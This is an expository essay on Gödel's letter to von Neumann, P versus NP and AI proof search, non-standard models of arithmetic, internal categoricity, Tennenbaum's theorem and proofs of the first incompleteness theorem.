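Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, considered a machine that determines whether a first-order formula F has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the largest number of steps the machine needs for any F. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine, and stated that it grows at least in proportion to n. If some machine achieved k·n or even k·n² steps, he wrote, it could entirely replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. One would pick n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless.

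With the same alphabet of sixteen symbols, there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ texts of length n = 1,000, whereas n² is a million. Gödel still thought such a machine was entirely possible, because he knew no way to prove a stronger lower bound and knew of other finite problems in which a clever method replaces trial and error with a similarly short calculation. He wondered whether testing a number for primality was one of them, and since 2002 mathematicians have known that it is.

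According to Urquhart (2010), *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, the letter came to light around 1989 and may contain the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² for an input of length n. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a completed sudoku. The question, which Stephen Cook posed in 1971, is whether the two classes are the same.

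Gödel's problem belongs to NP because a program can check a proof quickly. It is also as hard as any problem in NP. Cook showed that every such problem translates quickly into a question of whether some choice of true and false makes a propositional formula true. Take (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p, and turn it into the first-order sentence

(T(a) ∧ ¬T(b)) → ∃x ∃y ((T(x) ∨ T(y)) ∧ ¬T(x)).

If some choice of truth values works, the sentence has a short proof, which substitutes a for each variable set to true and b for each variable set to false. In this example, it substitutes b for x and a for y. If no choice works, the sentence is false in a structure with two objects where T holds only of a, so it has no proof. A machine that quickly found all short proofs would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's lower bound and showed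 that finding short proofs is NP-hard even in propositional logic.

So the number of steps can stay within some polynomial if and only if P = NP. Gödel hoped for a tighter bound, since a machine that needed n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. Most researchers think P and NP differ. The question was still open in November 2026, although Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs.

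It is easy to read too much into people's failure to find a short proof. An OpenAI model recently found an eight-page proof for a question in number theory that had been open for decades, and the mathematician Ben Green cut it to five pages. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (凤凰网, 2026), the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P ≠ NP, since anyone with the training can check in hours what experts had failed to find in decades. But this case shows only that people had trouble finding the proof, which a machine did find.

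### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Buss argues against Gödel's optimism. He says that discovering mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in finding proofs of moderate length. If so, no machine can find such proofs both reliably and fast. But his first premise is close to what Gödel was asking about.

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo try to derive the difficulty from theorems instead. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, which the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* published in October 2025, argue as follows:

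- Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding provability in a system such as ZFC accurately measures how difficult it is.
- For a wide range of systems, this complexity is high.
- If a problem has high complexity, it is inherently difficult to decide arbitrary instances of it with any hardware that people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not make open questions much easier to settle. For the second premise they cite the undecidability of provability, Fischer and Rabin's bounds, and the hardness of propositional logic. They also argue that parallel calculation does not let neural networks escape these limits. A chip does a fixed number of calculations at once, so it speeds up the work by a fixed factor, while the number of cases grows without limit.

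I find the second premise beyond dispute, and the weak point is the step from "arbitrary instances" to the questions mathematicians ask.

Worst-case theorems guarantee that hard sentences exist, but not that the Goldbach conjecture is one of them. Church's theorem doesn't apply to any single sentence, since either a program that prints "provable" or one that prints "not provable" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The theorems also hold for any rule-following procedure, whether a person or a machine carries it out, and people have still settled a great many questions. The questions they choose must therefore be easier than the worst cases, and nothing in the theorems prevents a machine from being better at those than people are.

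SAT solvers routinely handle enormous propositional formulas even though no known method is fast on all of them, so worst cases can be a poor guide to practice. The same may be true of mathematics as a whole. If each step offers b choices, a blind search for a proof D steps deep takes about b^D steps, yet people find long proofs. This may be a selection effect, in which mathematicians mostly end up with the theorems whose proofs are within reach. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, expect AI agents that explore mathematics to teach us about all of it as well as "the small ribbons conducive to human understanding". There is also some direct evidence that difficulty depends on the solver. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports signs that leading AI systems cope better with rising difficulty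 than strong human solvers do on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems solved by writing programs. Part of the reason may be that AI writes code faster, so the result may not carry over to research.

Dean and Naibo anticipate the objection. They compare it to testing numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 for primality, which is easier than testing numbers in general, and they grant that the questions mathematicians choose might be a similar special case. Their reply is that the successes of machines up to 2024 were special in another way. They examine three:

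- In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, on whether three short equations suffice to define Boolean algebras. The successful run took eight days, and the resulting derivation has 13 lines.
- In 2016 a SAT solver showed that however one colours the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours, some a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof takes up 200 terabytes.
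- In 2024 a language model, in a loop of about 2.5 million rounds, wrote programs that produced larger cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line, than anyone had found.

In each case, they argue, the machine generated candidates and tested them until one worked. This method can confirm only that something exists. If the required derivation from the Robbins equations had not existed, EQP would have searched forever. Goldbach's conjecture and many other famous conjectures concern all numbers, so no amount of testing can prove them.

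Dean and Naibo acknowledge a gap in this reply. Whether a sentence has a proof is a question about whether something exists, so a machine can search for a proof of a universal statement just as EQP did. They answer that such a search is much harder in practice, partly because the proof may need induction on a formula that does not appear in the statement, and no general method limits how complicated that formula must be. That is true, but people face the same obstacle.

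Part of Dean and Naibo's evidence is also out of date. In a 2025 blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they wrote that they knew of no significant open question about all numbers that automated methods had resolved, and they discussed the Riemann hypothesis as a question of this form. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with a proof found using AI, which Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, describes as 17 million lines of Lean.

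Dean and Naibo are right that nobody has a good theory of how hard mathematicians' actual questions are. They call for a measure of "natural case complexity" and know of no systematic attempt at one. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers informally suggests a measure that would at least apply to single theorems. He would measure the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest hint from which experts could reconstruct it. On this measure, a proof gets easier as the experts learn more, and a machine that knows different things from them may need a longer or shorter hint.

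## Saying which numbers are meant: non-standard models

Goldbach's conjecture is about the numbers we reach by counting: 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. When a machine proves a sentence from PA, the sentence is true in every model of PA, including models that contain objects we could never reach by counting from 0. No first-order axioms for arithmetic exclude such objects. Yet people seem to know which numbers they mean, and some philosophers have suspected that no formal system, and so perhaps no machine, could have this knowledge.

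### The compactness theorem

The extra objects come from the compactness theorem, by which a set of first-order axioms has a model if every finite subset of it has one.

This holds because proofs are finite. By the completeness theorem, a set of axioms without a model is inconsistent. The proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many of the axioms, so that finite subset has no model either.

### A number larger than every ordinary number

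Let x < y stand for ∃z (x + Sz = y). Take the axioms of PA, add a new name c, and add one more axiom for each ordinary number:

- 0 < c
- S0 < c
- SS0 < c, and so on.

Every finite selection from this list has a model, namely the ordinary numbers with c chosen large enough. If the largest number in the selection is 1,000, c can be 1,001. By compactness, some structure satisfies all the axioms. In that structure c is greater than every ordinary number, so the structure is a non-standard model of PA. Skolem constructed the first models of this kind in 1934 by a different method.

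Adding more axioms doesn't rule out non-standard models. Suppose we add every first-order sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers, which is more than any computer could list. Each finite selection of the axioms is still true of the ordinary numbers with a large enough c, so a non-standard model still exists. Every first-order sentence of arithmetic, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is true in this model exactly when it is true of the ordinary numbers. We would like to add "x = 0 or x = S0 or x = SS0 or …", but a first-order formula must be finite.

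### What such a model looks like

Whatever PA proves about all numbers is true of c as well. PA proves that every number except 0 comes directly after another, so there is a c − 1, a c − 2 and so on, as well as a c + 1, a c + 2 and so on. None of these is an ordinary number, because if c − 5 were 12, c would be 17. So c belongs to a chain that runs forever in both directions, like the integers.

The number c + c lies in a higher chain than c, since it is greater than c + n for every ordinary n. PA also proves that every number is even or odd, so some number d is half of c or half of c − 1. This d can't be ordinary, because then c would be too. The gap between d and c is at least d, so d lies in a lower chain than c. There is therefore no highest or lowest chain. Similarly, the midpoint between numbers in two different chains, rounded down if necessary, lies in a chain between theirs. The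 whole model consists of the ordinary numbers followed by copies of the integers, which are densely ordered, as the fractions are.

If a non-standard model is countable, meaning that its objects can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, its chains are ordered exactly like the fractions. All countable non-standard models therefore have the same order, but they differ in how addition and multiplication work. There are as many different countable non-standard models as there are real numbers.

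Induction does not rule out the extra numbers, because PA has induction axioms only for properties that a formula can express, and no formula expresses "x is ordinary" in this model. If one did, every number in the model would be ordinary by induction, since 0 is ordinary and Sx is ordinary whenever x is. But the induction axioms are all true in the model, and c is not ordinary. It follows that a formula true of every ordinary number in the model must also be true of some extra number, because otherwise it would express "x is ordinary". Logicians call this overspill.

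Extra numbers also affect sentences about programs. "This program stops" means that the program stops after some number of steps. In a non-standard model, that number can be one of the extra numbers, and then the sentence is true in the model although the program actually runs forever. By the completeness theorem, such a model exists whenever a program runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does.

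### Dedekind's axioms

In 1888, before anyone had separated first-order from second-order logic, the German mathematician Richard Dedekind gave a description of the numbers that leaves no room for c. Väänänen (2020), in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*, writes it as a second-order sentence with three parts:

- ∀x ∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y)
- ∀x (Sx ≠ 0)
- ∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(Sx))) → ∀x X(x))

The capital X ranges over all sets of objects, including those that no formula describes. One of these sets contains just the ordinary numbers. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the third part it contains every object, and c cannot exist. Addition and multiplication need no axioms of their own, because second-order logic can define them from S.

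Dedekind proved that these axioms fix the numbers up to isomorphism, which means that any two structures satisfying them are copies of each other. Given two such structures, one with 0 and S and the other with 0′ and S′, we pair 0 with 0′, and whenever x is paired with y, we pair Sx with S′y. We make no other pairs.

Each object in the first structure has exactly one partner. 0 has only 0′, because 0 is not a successor and the second rule gives partners only to successors. If x has exactly one partner y, then Sx has only S′y, because by the first axiom Sx is the successor of x alone. So the set of objects with exactly one partner contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, and by induction it contains everything. The same argument shows that each object in the second structure has exactly one partner in the first. The pairing therefore matches the two structures one to one, and it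 respects 0 and S.

Logicians call axioms with this property categorical. Since all their models are copies of each other, every sentence A of arithmetic is either true in all of them or false in all of them. Therefore either A or ¬A is a consequence of Dedekind's axioms.

No formal system can prove all these consequences and nothing else, because it would then settle every sentence of arithmetic, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out. According to Väänänen (2026), in *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux*, Gödel pointed out this limitation at the Königsberg meeting in 1930, and his dissertation had already contained a related remark about the real numbers. If someone proved that the axioms for the real numbers leave a question open, and if every consistent set of axioms had a model, then those axioms would have two non-isomorphic models, one for each answer. But all models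 of those axioms are provably isomorphic. Gödel left the remark out of the published version.

Compactness also fails in second-order logic. If we add a name c and the axioms 0 < c, S0 < c and so on to Dedekind's axioms, every finite subset of the list has a model, but the whole list has none. The list is still consistent, because a derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and those have a model. In first-order logic, every consistent set of axioms has a model.

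### Henkin's reading

In 1950 Henkin proposed a weaker reading of second-order sentences, in which X ranges only over a collection of sets specified as part of the model. The collection may leave sets out, but it must contain every set that a formula defines, even if the formula itself uses variables like X.

With this change, a sentence has a proof by the usual rules of second-order logic exactly when it is true in all of Henkin's models. Completeness and compactness hold again, so there are again models that contain c. In those models, the collection does not include the set of ordinary numbers, which would violate the induction axiom. The axiom is true there because it applies only to sets in the collection.

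A derivation on paper or in a computer is the same string of symbols whichever interpretation its author intends. In Lean, for example, the induction principle covers every property of natural numbers, and one can prove Dedekind's theorem. But we can also interpret Lean's rules inside a non-standard model of set theory, where Lean's natural numbers include extra elements.

### The argument from our grasp of number

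The English philosopher Michael Dummett discussed the resulting puzzle in a 1963 essay, *The philosophical significance of Gödel's theorem*. As Wright (1994) puts the problem, arithmetic seems to be about a definite conception we have in mind, yet any systematic description of it leaves some statements undetermined. If meaning comes from use, it is hard to see how we could mean something more definite than our rules for using the words.

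A case against mechanism can start from here:

- People have a definite concept of number, which covers 0, 1, 2 and so on and excludes objects like c.
- No formal system fully expresses this concept.
- A machine can acquire only concepts that some formal system fully expresses.
- So people are not machines.

Dummett held that our use of numbers in proofs fully determines the concept of number, but that no formal system covers all the proofs we would accept. Button (2018), in *Mathematical internal realism*, finds that this position comes close to implying that either we are not machines or we lack the concept of number. He does not take the second possibility seriously and does not want a philosophy of mathematics to settle whether we are machines, so he rejects the position. Moore (1998), in *More on "the philosophical significance of Gödel's theorem"*, replies to Dummett that even if meaning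 is use, we need not be able to capture every arithmetical truth.

The second premise is much easier to defend than the conclusion. In Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), the logician Stanisław Krajewski accepts that we cannot fully describe our notion of natural number, but denies that Gödel's theorems show that the mind is more than a machine.

### Doubts that anyone has such a grasp

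Skolem and, much later, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that our axioms single out one structure for anyone. Their doubts threaten the first premise.

We can try to specify the numbers by Dedekind's axioms, with X ranging over all sets, but this requires us to understand "all sets". Button, developing Putnam's argument, asks how we learned what that means. Nobody is born with this concept, and playing with small collections of objects does not settle what an arbitrary infinite set is. If we learned it from a theory of sets, that theory has non-standard models too, and in some of them "all sets" leaves out the set of ordinary numbers. We would then need a further theory to explain how we understand the theory of sets, and so on without end. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, add that the collection of all sets of numbers is far more problematic than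 the numbers it is supposed to explain.

Someone might instead use time to say which numbers are meant. In some models of PA, a computer's search for a contradiction in PA ends after a non-standard number of steps, but we expect never to see it end. This suggests that we expect the moments of time to follow one another as the ordinary numbers do. But a machine can also predict that the search will never end, by reasoning in ZFC, which proves that PA is consistent. To prove that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will never end, a machine or a person would need a stronger system. Observation can't confirm that time has this structure either, since at any moment we have seen only finitely many steps.

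Button and Smith observe in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* that a sceptic who uses models to show that mathematical language has many interpretations is already treating the language of models as clear. Formal systems also require a clear notion of "finite", because formulas and proofs are finite strings, a fact on which the compactness theorem depends. If "finite" has no definite meaning, then neither does "provable in PA". So it makes little sense to doubt the ordinary numbers while treating formal systems as unproblematic.

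### Comparing two people's numbers

Button and Sean Walsh have developed another answer, which avoids models. Button imagines two people, Solange and Tristan, who have both learned the axioms of arithmetic. They may not have the same objects in mind, but they can prove that their numbers have the same structure. Logicians call this internal categoricity.

Button's version uses the rules of second-order logic, and Väänänen proves a first-order version. Suppose Solange uses 0, S, + and ×, and Tristan uses 0′, S′, +′ and ×′. Each accepts PA in their own symbols, and each also accepts induction for formulas that contain the other's symbols. Say that b is a partner of a if there is a list of pairs that starts with (0, 0′), goes from each pair (x, y) to (Sx, S′y), and ends with (a, b). Arithmetic can code such a list as a single number, so a formula can express "b is a partner of a".

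The rest of the proof is by induction, starting with 0, which has the partner 0′. If a has the partner b, adding one more pair to the list shows that Sa has the partner S′b. So each of Solange's numbers has a partner. Further inductions show that each has only one partner, that the pairing covers all of Tristan's numbers, and that it respects addition and multiplication.

The theorem is consistent with the existence of non-standard models, because it allows both people to have extra numbers as long as these match. Suppose instead that Solange's numbers are the ordinary ones and Tristan's include c. The formula "x is a partner of one of Solange's numbers" is then true of 0′, and whenever it is true of a number it is true of the next one, but it is false of c. Tristan's numbers therefore violate induction once induction covers Solange's symbols.

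*Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse (2025)* explains the appeal of internal categoricity. Someone who relies on Dedekind's theorem justifies the uniqueness of the numbers by appealing to a much more complex structure, while Solange and Tristan need only a finite proof.

Button draws the stronger conclusion that every arithmetical question has a determinate answer, even though the axioms leave some open. Button's reason is that, for every sentence A of arithmetic, the second-order rules prove that either A is true of everything that satisfies the axioms or ¬A is. So if Solange accepts Goldbach's conjecture and Tristan rejects it, one of them is wrong.

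It is doubtful that a formal proof can establish so much. Picollo and Waxman argue in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics* that internal categoricity may explain how we pick out a unique structure, but that determinate answers require more. Button acknowledges that a similar theorem about sets has an awkward consequence, since it implies that the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, also has a determinate answer. Many people will doubt that this can be shown so easily.

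Whatever the theorem achieves for people, it also achieves for machines. Its proof is entirely formal, so two computers could prove the theorem about each other's numbers.

### Numbers one can add

In 1959 the American logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that the standard model is the only countable model of PA in which addition is computable. Addition is computable in a countable model if its objects can be labelled with ordinary numbers so that a program can take the labels of any two objects and return the label of their sum.

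The proof resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Let pₖ be the k-th prime number, and let program k be the k-th program in a list of all programs. For every ordinary n there is a number d such that, for each k below n, pₖ divides d exactly when program k, run on its own text, outputs 0 within n steps. We get d by multiplying together the primes pₖ for which program k does this. PA can express this property of n, so in a non-standard model it also holds, by overspill, for some extra number e. Let d now be such a number for e.

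Let k be an ordinary number. If program k really outputs 0 on its own text, it does so after an ordinary number of steps. That number is less than e, so pₖ divides d. If the program outputs 1, pₖ does not divide d. If it never stops, pₖ may or may not divide d.

Suppose a program could add in this model. It could then test whether pₖ divides d by trying one object q after another until pₖ copies of q, plus a remainder smaller than pₖ, add up to d. PA proves that such a q exists, so the search always ends. Some program would therefore carry out this test for any given text, and output 1 if pₖ divides d and 0 if not. Suppose this program runs on its own text. If it outputs 0, its prime divides d, so it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, its prime does not divide d, so it should have output 0. Both cases are contradictions, so addition in the model is not computable.

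Halbach and Horsten use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how we pick out the numbers we mean. They hold that numbers are things we can calculate with, so objects we couldn't add even in principle would not be numbers. On their final proposal, the intended models of arithmetic are systems of notation, such as decimal or Roman numerals, that satisfy the axioms of PA and have computable operations. By the theorem, all of these have the same structure. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) describe the position as combining "know-that", the axioms, with "know-how", a method of calculation.

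Button and Smith object that "computable" means computable in a finite number of steps, and the sceptic was asking what "finite" means. They compare Tennenbaum's theorem with a simpler one, that a model of PA is standard if each of its numbers has only finitely many numbers below it, which nobody would expect to persuade the sceptic. Halbach and Horsten say that by "computable" they mean the practical ability to manipulate symbols, but in practice we add only fairly small numbers, and extending this ability to all numbers requires the word "finite" again. *Models and Computability* goes further and argues that Tennenbaum's theorem is instead a reason to treat some of our computational vocabulary as relative to a model.

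Tennenbaum's theorem also depends on taking addition or multiplication as basic. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, rewrote PA in other symbols and showed that the resulting theory has a computable non-standard model. The two theories are equivalent in the sense that each set of symbols can define the other and the theorems correspond. Pakhomov also showed that this is impossible if one adds all true sentences of arithmetic to PA. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, proved that it remains possible if one adds all true sentences up to any fixed level of complexity.

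These results limit Halbach and Horsten's proposal but do not refute it. Being able to compute Pakhomov's basic relation would not by itself exclude extra numbers, but people also learn to add. Computers also have the ability that, according to Halbach and Horsten, determines which numbers are meant, so the proposal works for both people and machines or, if the sceptic is right, for neither.

### What is left between people and machines

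The case against mechanism is weakest at its third premise, that a machine can acquire only concepts that some formal system fully expresses. A formal system can describe everything a computer does with its symbols, but it doesn't follow that the system alone fixes what the symbols mean. We assume that a pocket calculator adds standard numbers, even though it has no better axioms than PA. If a person's words can get a definite meaning from something besides axioms, such as counting things, adding, or talking with others, the theorems give no reason why a machine's words could not. Perhaps definite meaning also requires something machines lack, such as conscious understanding, but that is a claim about minds and would need its own argument.

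It is also unclear what practical difference the grasp would make. A person and a machine that both work from PA derive the same theorems, and PA proves every correct sum of particular numbers. Having the ordinary numbers in mind would give people a mathematical advantage only if it let them settle questions the axioms leave open. They would then be proving things the machine could not, and we could compare their results with the machine's without first deciding what either means by "number".

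## Building a statement a system cannot settle: the first incompleteness theorem

For every consistent formal system that contains a little arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement about numbers that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the proof also shows how to construct such a statement, so a program given a description of the system can write one out. It is a universal arithmetical statement, like Goldbach's conjecture.

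"A little arithmetic" usually means Robinson arithmetic, or Q, named after the mathematician Raphael Robinson. Q has PA's axioms for S, + and ×, but replaces induction with the axiom that every number except 0 comes directly after another. Q can't prove that 1 + x = x + 1 for all x, but it proves every correct sum and product of particular numbers. The theorem also covers systems in other languages, such as ZFC, if they can define the numbers and prove the axioms of Q about them.

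### Turning formulas and proofs into numbers

The sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, while formulas and proofs are texts. So Gödel assigned each text a number, which logicians now call its Gödel number or code.

If we number the symbols of the language, a formula becomes a list of numbers. We can pack the list 3, 7, 1, 4 into a single number by using its items as exponents of the first four primes: 2³ × 3⁷ × 5¹ × 7⁴ = 210,039,480. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so a program can recover the list by counting how many times it can divide the number by 2, then by 3, and so on. If the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 5, the formula 0 = 0 gets the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. A proof is a list of formulas, so we code each formula and then pack the list of codes in the same way.

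Any scheme for coding formulas and proofs as numbers will do if a program can convert in both directions. A computer file is a string of zeros and ones, which we can read as a binary number. If we treat the sixteen symbols of PA's alphabet as digits in base sixteen, the three-line proof that 1 is not 0 becomes a number with 32 or 33 decimal digits.

The language of arithmetic has no symbols for powers or lists, so Gödel used remainders to describe lists with + and × alone. For example, the pair 542,532 and 12 represents the list 3, 7, 1, 4. Adding 1 to each of the first four multiples of 12 gives 13, 25, 37 and 49, and dividing 542,532 by these leaves the remainders 3, 7, 1 and 4. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every finite list has such a pair. A formula can express that dividing c by m leaves the remainder r, because this means that r is less than m and ∃q (c = (q × m) + r). Once formulas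 can describe lists, they can also describe powers. For instance, 2ʸ is the last item of a list that starts with 1 and doubles y times.

### Checking a proof as a calculation

Let F be the system, and write ⌜A⌝ for the code of a formula A. Inside a formula, a number m stands for the term with m copies of S in front of 0.

A program can check whether x is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code y. Its run is a finite list of states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. Since formulas can describe lists, there is a formula Proof(x, y) that expresses that the check succeeds. F can also settle the outcome for any particular numbers:

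- If m is the code of a proof of A, then F proves Proof(m, ⌜A⌝).
- If m is not the code of a proof of A, then F proves ¬Proof(m, ⌜A⌝).

In both cases F's proof follows the calculation, which consists of sums, products and comparisons of particular numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the properties that a consistent system can settle case by case in this way are exactly those that a program can decide. This holds for both Q and ZFC, so stronger axioms do not add any such properties.

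Let Provable(y) be the formula ∃x Proof(x, y). If F proves A, then the proof has some code m, so F proves Proof(m, ⌜A⌝) and therefore Provable(⌜A⌝). But if F does not prove A, it need not prove ¬Provable(⌜A⌝), which is a claim about all numbers. If a consistent F always proved it, a program could decide which sentences F proves by searching for a proof of A and a proof of ¬Provable(⌜A⌝) at the same time. By Church's theorem, no program can do this.

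### The diagonal lemma

The next step is to find a sentence G that F proves equivalent to ¬Provable(⌜G⌝). G can't contain the term for its own code, because a formula that contains the term for n has a code larger than n. But G can describe a calculation whose result is its own code.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine used a similar trick in English. Adapted to proofs, it gives this sentence:

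"has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation.

If we follow the instruction and put the quoted phrase in front of the phrase itself, we get the whole sentence. So the sentence is about itself, although it quotes only part of itself.

In arithmetic, substitution plays the part of quotation. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the formula we get by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable x with m. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the following proof, for any formula A(x):

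1. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x, x)). The language has no symbol for sub, so in full B(x) is "there is a y such that A(y), and y is the result of this substitution".
2. Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k), which is A(sub(k, k)).
3. To find sub(k, k), we take the formula with code k, which is B(x), and replace x with k. The result is B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) is the code of D.
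4. F can carry out this calculation, so F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". Suppose B(x) had the code 5,000. D would then be the sentence that A holds of the code of the sentence we get by substituting 5,000 for x in formula number 5,000, and that sentence is D itself.

This result is the diagonal lemma. When A(x) is ¬Provable(x), the lemma gives the Gödel sentence G, and F proves

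G ↔ ¬Provable(⌜G⌝).

People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this literally, because the lemma shows only that G and the formula expressing "G is not provable" have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. G is a sentence about sums and products. By Matiyasevich's theorem, it is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers.

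### Why F proves neither G nor ¬G

Suppose F proves G. The proof has a code, so F also proves Provable(⌜G⌝). But F proves that G is equivalent to ¬Provable(⌜G⌝), so it also proves ¬Provable(⌜G⌝) and is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

G is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G. If F is consistent, there is no such number, so G is true.

Now suppose that F is consistent and proves ¬G. Then F proves Provable(⌜G⌝), the formula stating that some number codes a proof of G. No number actually does, because a consistent system can't prove both G and ¬G, so F also proves ¬Proof(0, ⌜G⌝), ¬Proof(1, ⌜G⌝), ¬Proof(2, ⌜G⌝) and so on. F therefore proves that such a number exists and also rules out each number in turn. This is odd but not contradictory, because a proof can use only finitely many of these negative results, and no finite number of them conflicts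 with the claim that some other number, perhaps a larger one, codes a proof of G.

Logicians call a system 1-consistent if it never does this for a property a program can test. So if F is 1-consistent, it does not prove ¬G either. In 1931 Gödel assumed a stronger condition, ω-consistency, which rules out the same behaviour for every property a formula can express. Sound systems meet both conditions.

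The second half does need more than consistency. Let PA′ be PA together with the axiom ¬G, where G is the Gödel sentence of PA. PA′ is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from ¬G would amount to proving G in PA. Since ¬G is equivalent to "PA proves G", PA′ proves that PA proves G. Because PA′ contains PA and has ¬G as an axiom, it also proves that PA′ is inconsistent, and hence that PA′ proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence G′. But "PA′ proves G′" is equivalent to ¬G′, so PA′ refutes G′ even though PA′ is consistent. Aaronson (2011), in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calls a consistent system that proves its own inconsistency "self-hating".

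### Rosser's sentence

PA′ is still incomplete. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for incompleteness if one chooses a different sentence. A refutation of A is a proof of ¬A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that F proves equivalent to the statement that for every proof of R in F, there is a refutation of R with a smaller code.

Suppose that F is consistent and proves R, and let m be the code of the proof. Since F is consistent, it does not refute R, so for each number below m, F proves that the number does not code a refutation of R. Hence F proves that m codes a proof of R and that no smaller number codes a refutation. This contradicts R, so F also proves ¬R, contradicting its consistency.

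Suppose instead that F is consistent and proves ¬R, and let m be the code of that refutation. Then F has no proof of R, and F can prove that no number up to m codes one. So F proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than m, which would make m the code of the smaller refutation that R requires. F therefore proves R, which again contradicts its consistency.

Gödel's argument treats the two cases differently because it uses a search that may never end. In Rosser's argument, both cases require checking only finitely many numbers.

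### A proof from the halting problem

The theorem also follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input. If F were sound and complete and could describe the runs of programs, we could write a program that decides the halting problem by searching for a proof in F that the given program stops or a proof that it runs forever. Completeness would guarantee that one of these proofs exists, and soundness that its conclusion is true. No program can decide the halting problem, so no such F exists.

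Aaronson teaches the theorem this way to computer science students, partly because it avoids Gödel numbering, which he calls a "barf-inducingly ugly hack". But the argument assumes that F is sound, and it does not produce a particular sentence that F fails to settle. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) improves on both points. Let W be a program that takes the text p of a program, searches for a proof in F that p runs forever on input p, and stops if it finds one. Avigad then runs W on its own text.

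If F proved that W runs forever on its own text, W would find the proof and stop. Each step of that run can be proved in F, so F would also prove that W stops and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, W runs forever and F can't prove that it does. If F is also 1-consistent, it doesn't prove the false sentence that W stops. These are the same conditions as in Gödel's proof. Avigad regards "W runs forever on its own text" as a version of the Gödel sentence, with a search for a proof in place of the existence of a proof.

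Aaronson found that Rosser's version also has a proof of this kind, and a reader then pointed out that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook contains much the same argument. The argument concerns programs that output yes, output no, or run forever. Given any such program, a guesser must always stop and guess its output. The guess must be right if the program has an output, and may be anything if it runs forever.

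No program can correctly guess, for every program p, whether p outputs 0 or 1 when run on its own text, even if either guess is allowed when p never halts. If one could, a second program could compute that guess and output the opposite. Run on its own text, the second program would have to output both the guess and its opposite. For the same reason, no program can compute addition in a countable non-standard model of PA.

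But if F were both consistent and complete, we could do the task. We would search for a proof or a refutation in F of "this program outputs yes", and guess yes if we found a proof and no if we found a refutation. The search would end because F is complete. If the program outputs yes or no, the guess would be correct, because F can follow the program's run and prove or refute the sentence accordingly, and a consistent F cannot also do the opposite. Since the task is impossible, no consistent F of this kind is complete.

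### Why the completeness theorem still holds

Since F does not prove G, the completeness theorem guarantees a model of F in which G is false, even though G is true of the ordinary numbers.

In that model, some object e satisfies Proof(e, ⌜G⌝). It can't be an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number m, F proves ¬Proof(m, ⌜G⌝), and whatever F proves is true in all its models. So e is one of the extra elements of a non-standard model. If we decode e by the rules that hold in the model, we get something like a proof. Its last line is G, and each line satisfies the formula for being an axiom or following from earlier lines. But its length is an extra number, larger than every ordinary number, so no one could write it down, and it doesn't make G provable.

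G therefore does not follow from the axioms of PA, and it is a mistake to describe it as a consequence of them that has no proof. G does follow from Dedekind's second-order axioms, which have no non-standard models.

### One system at a time

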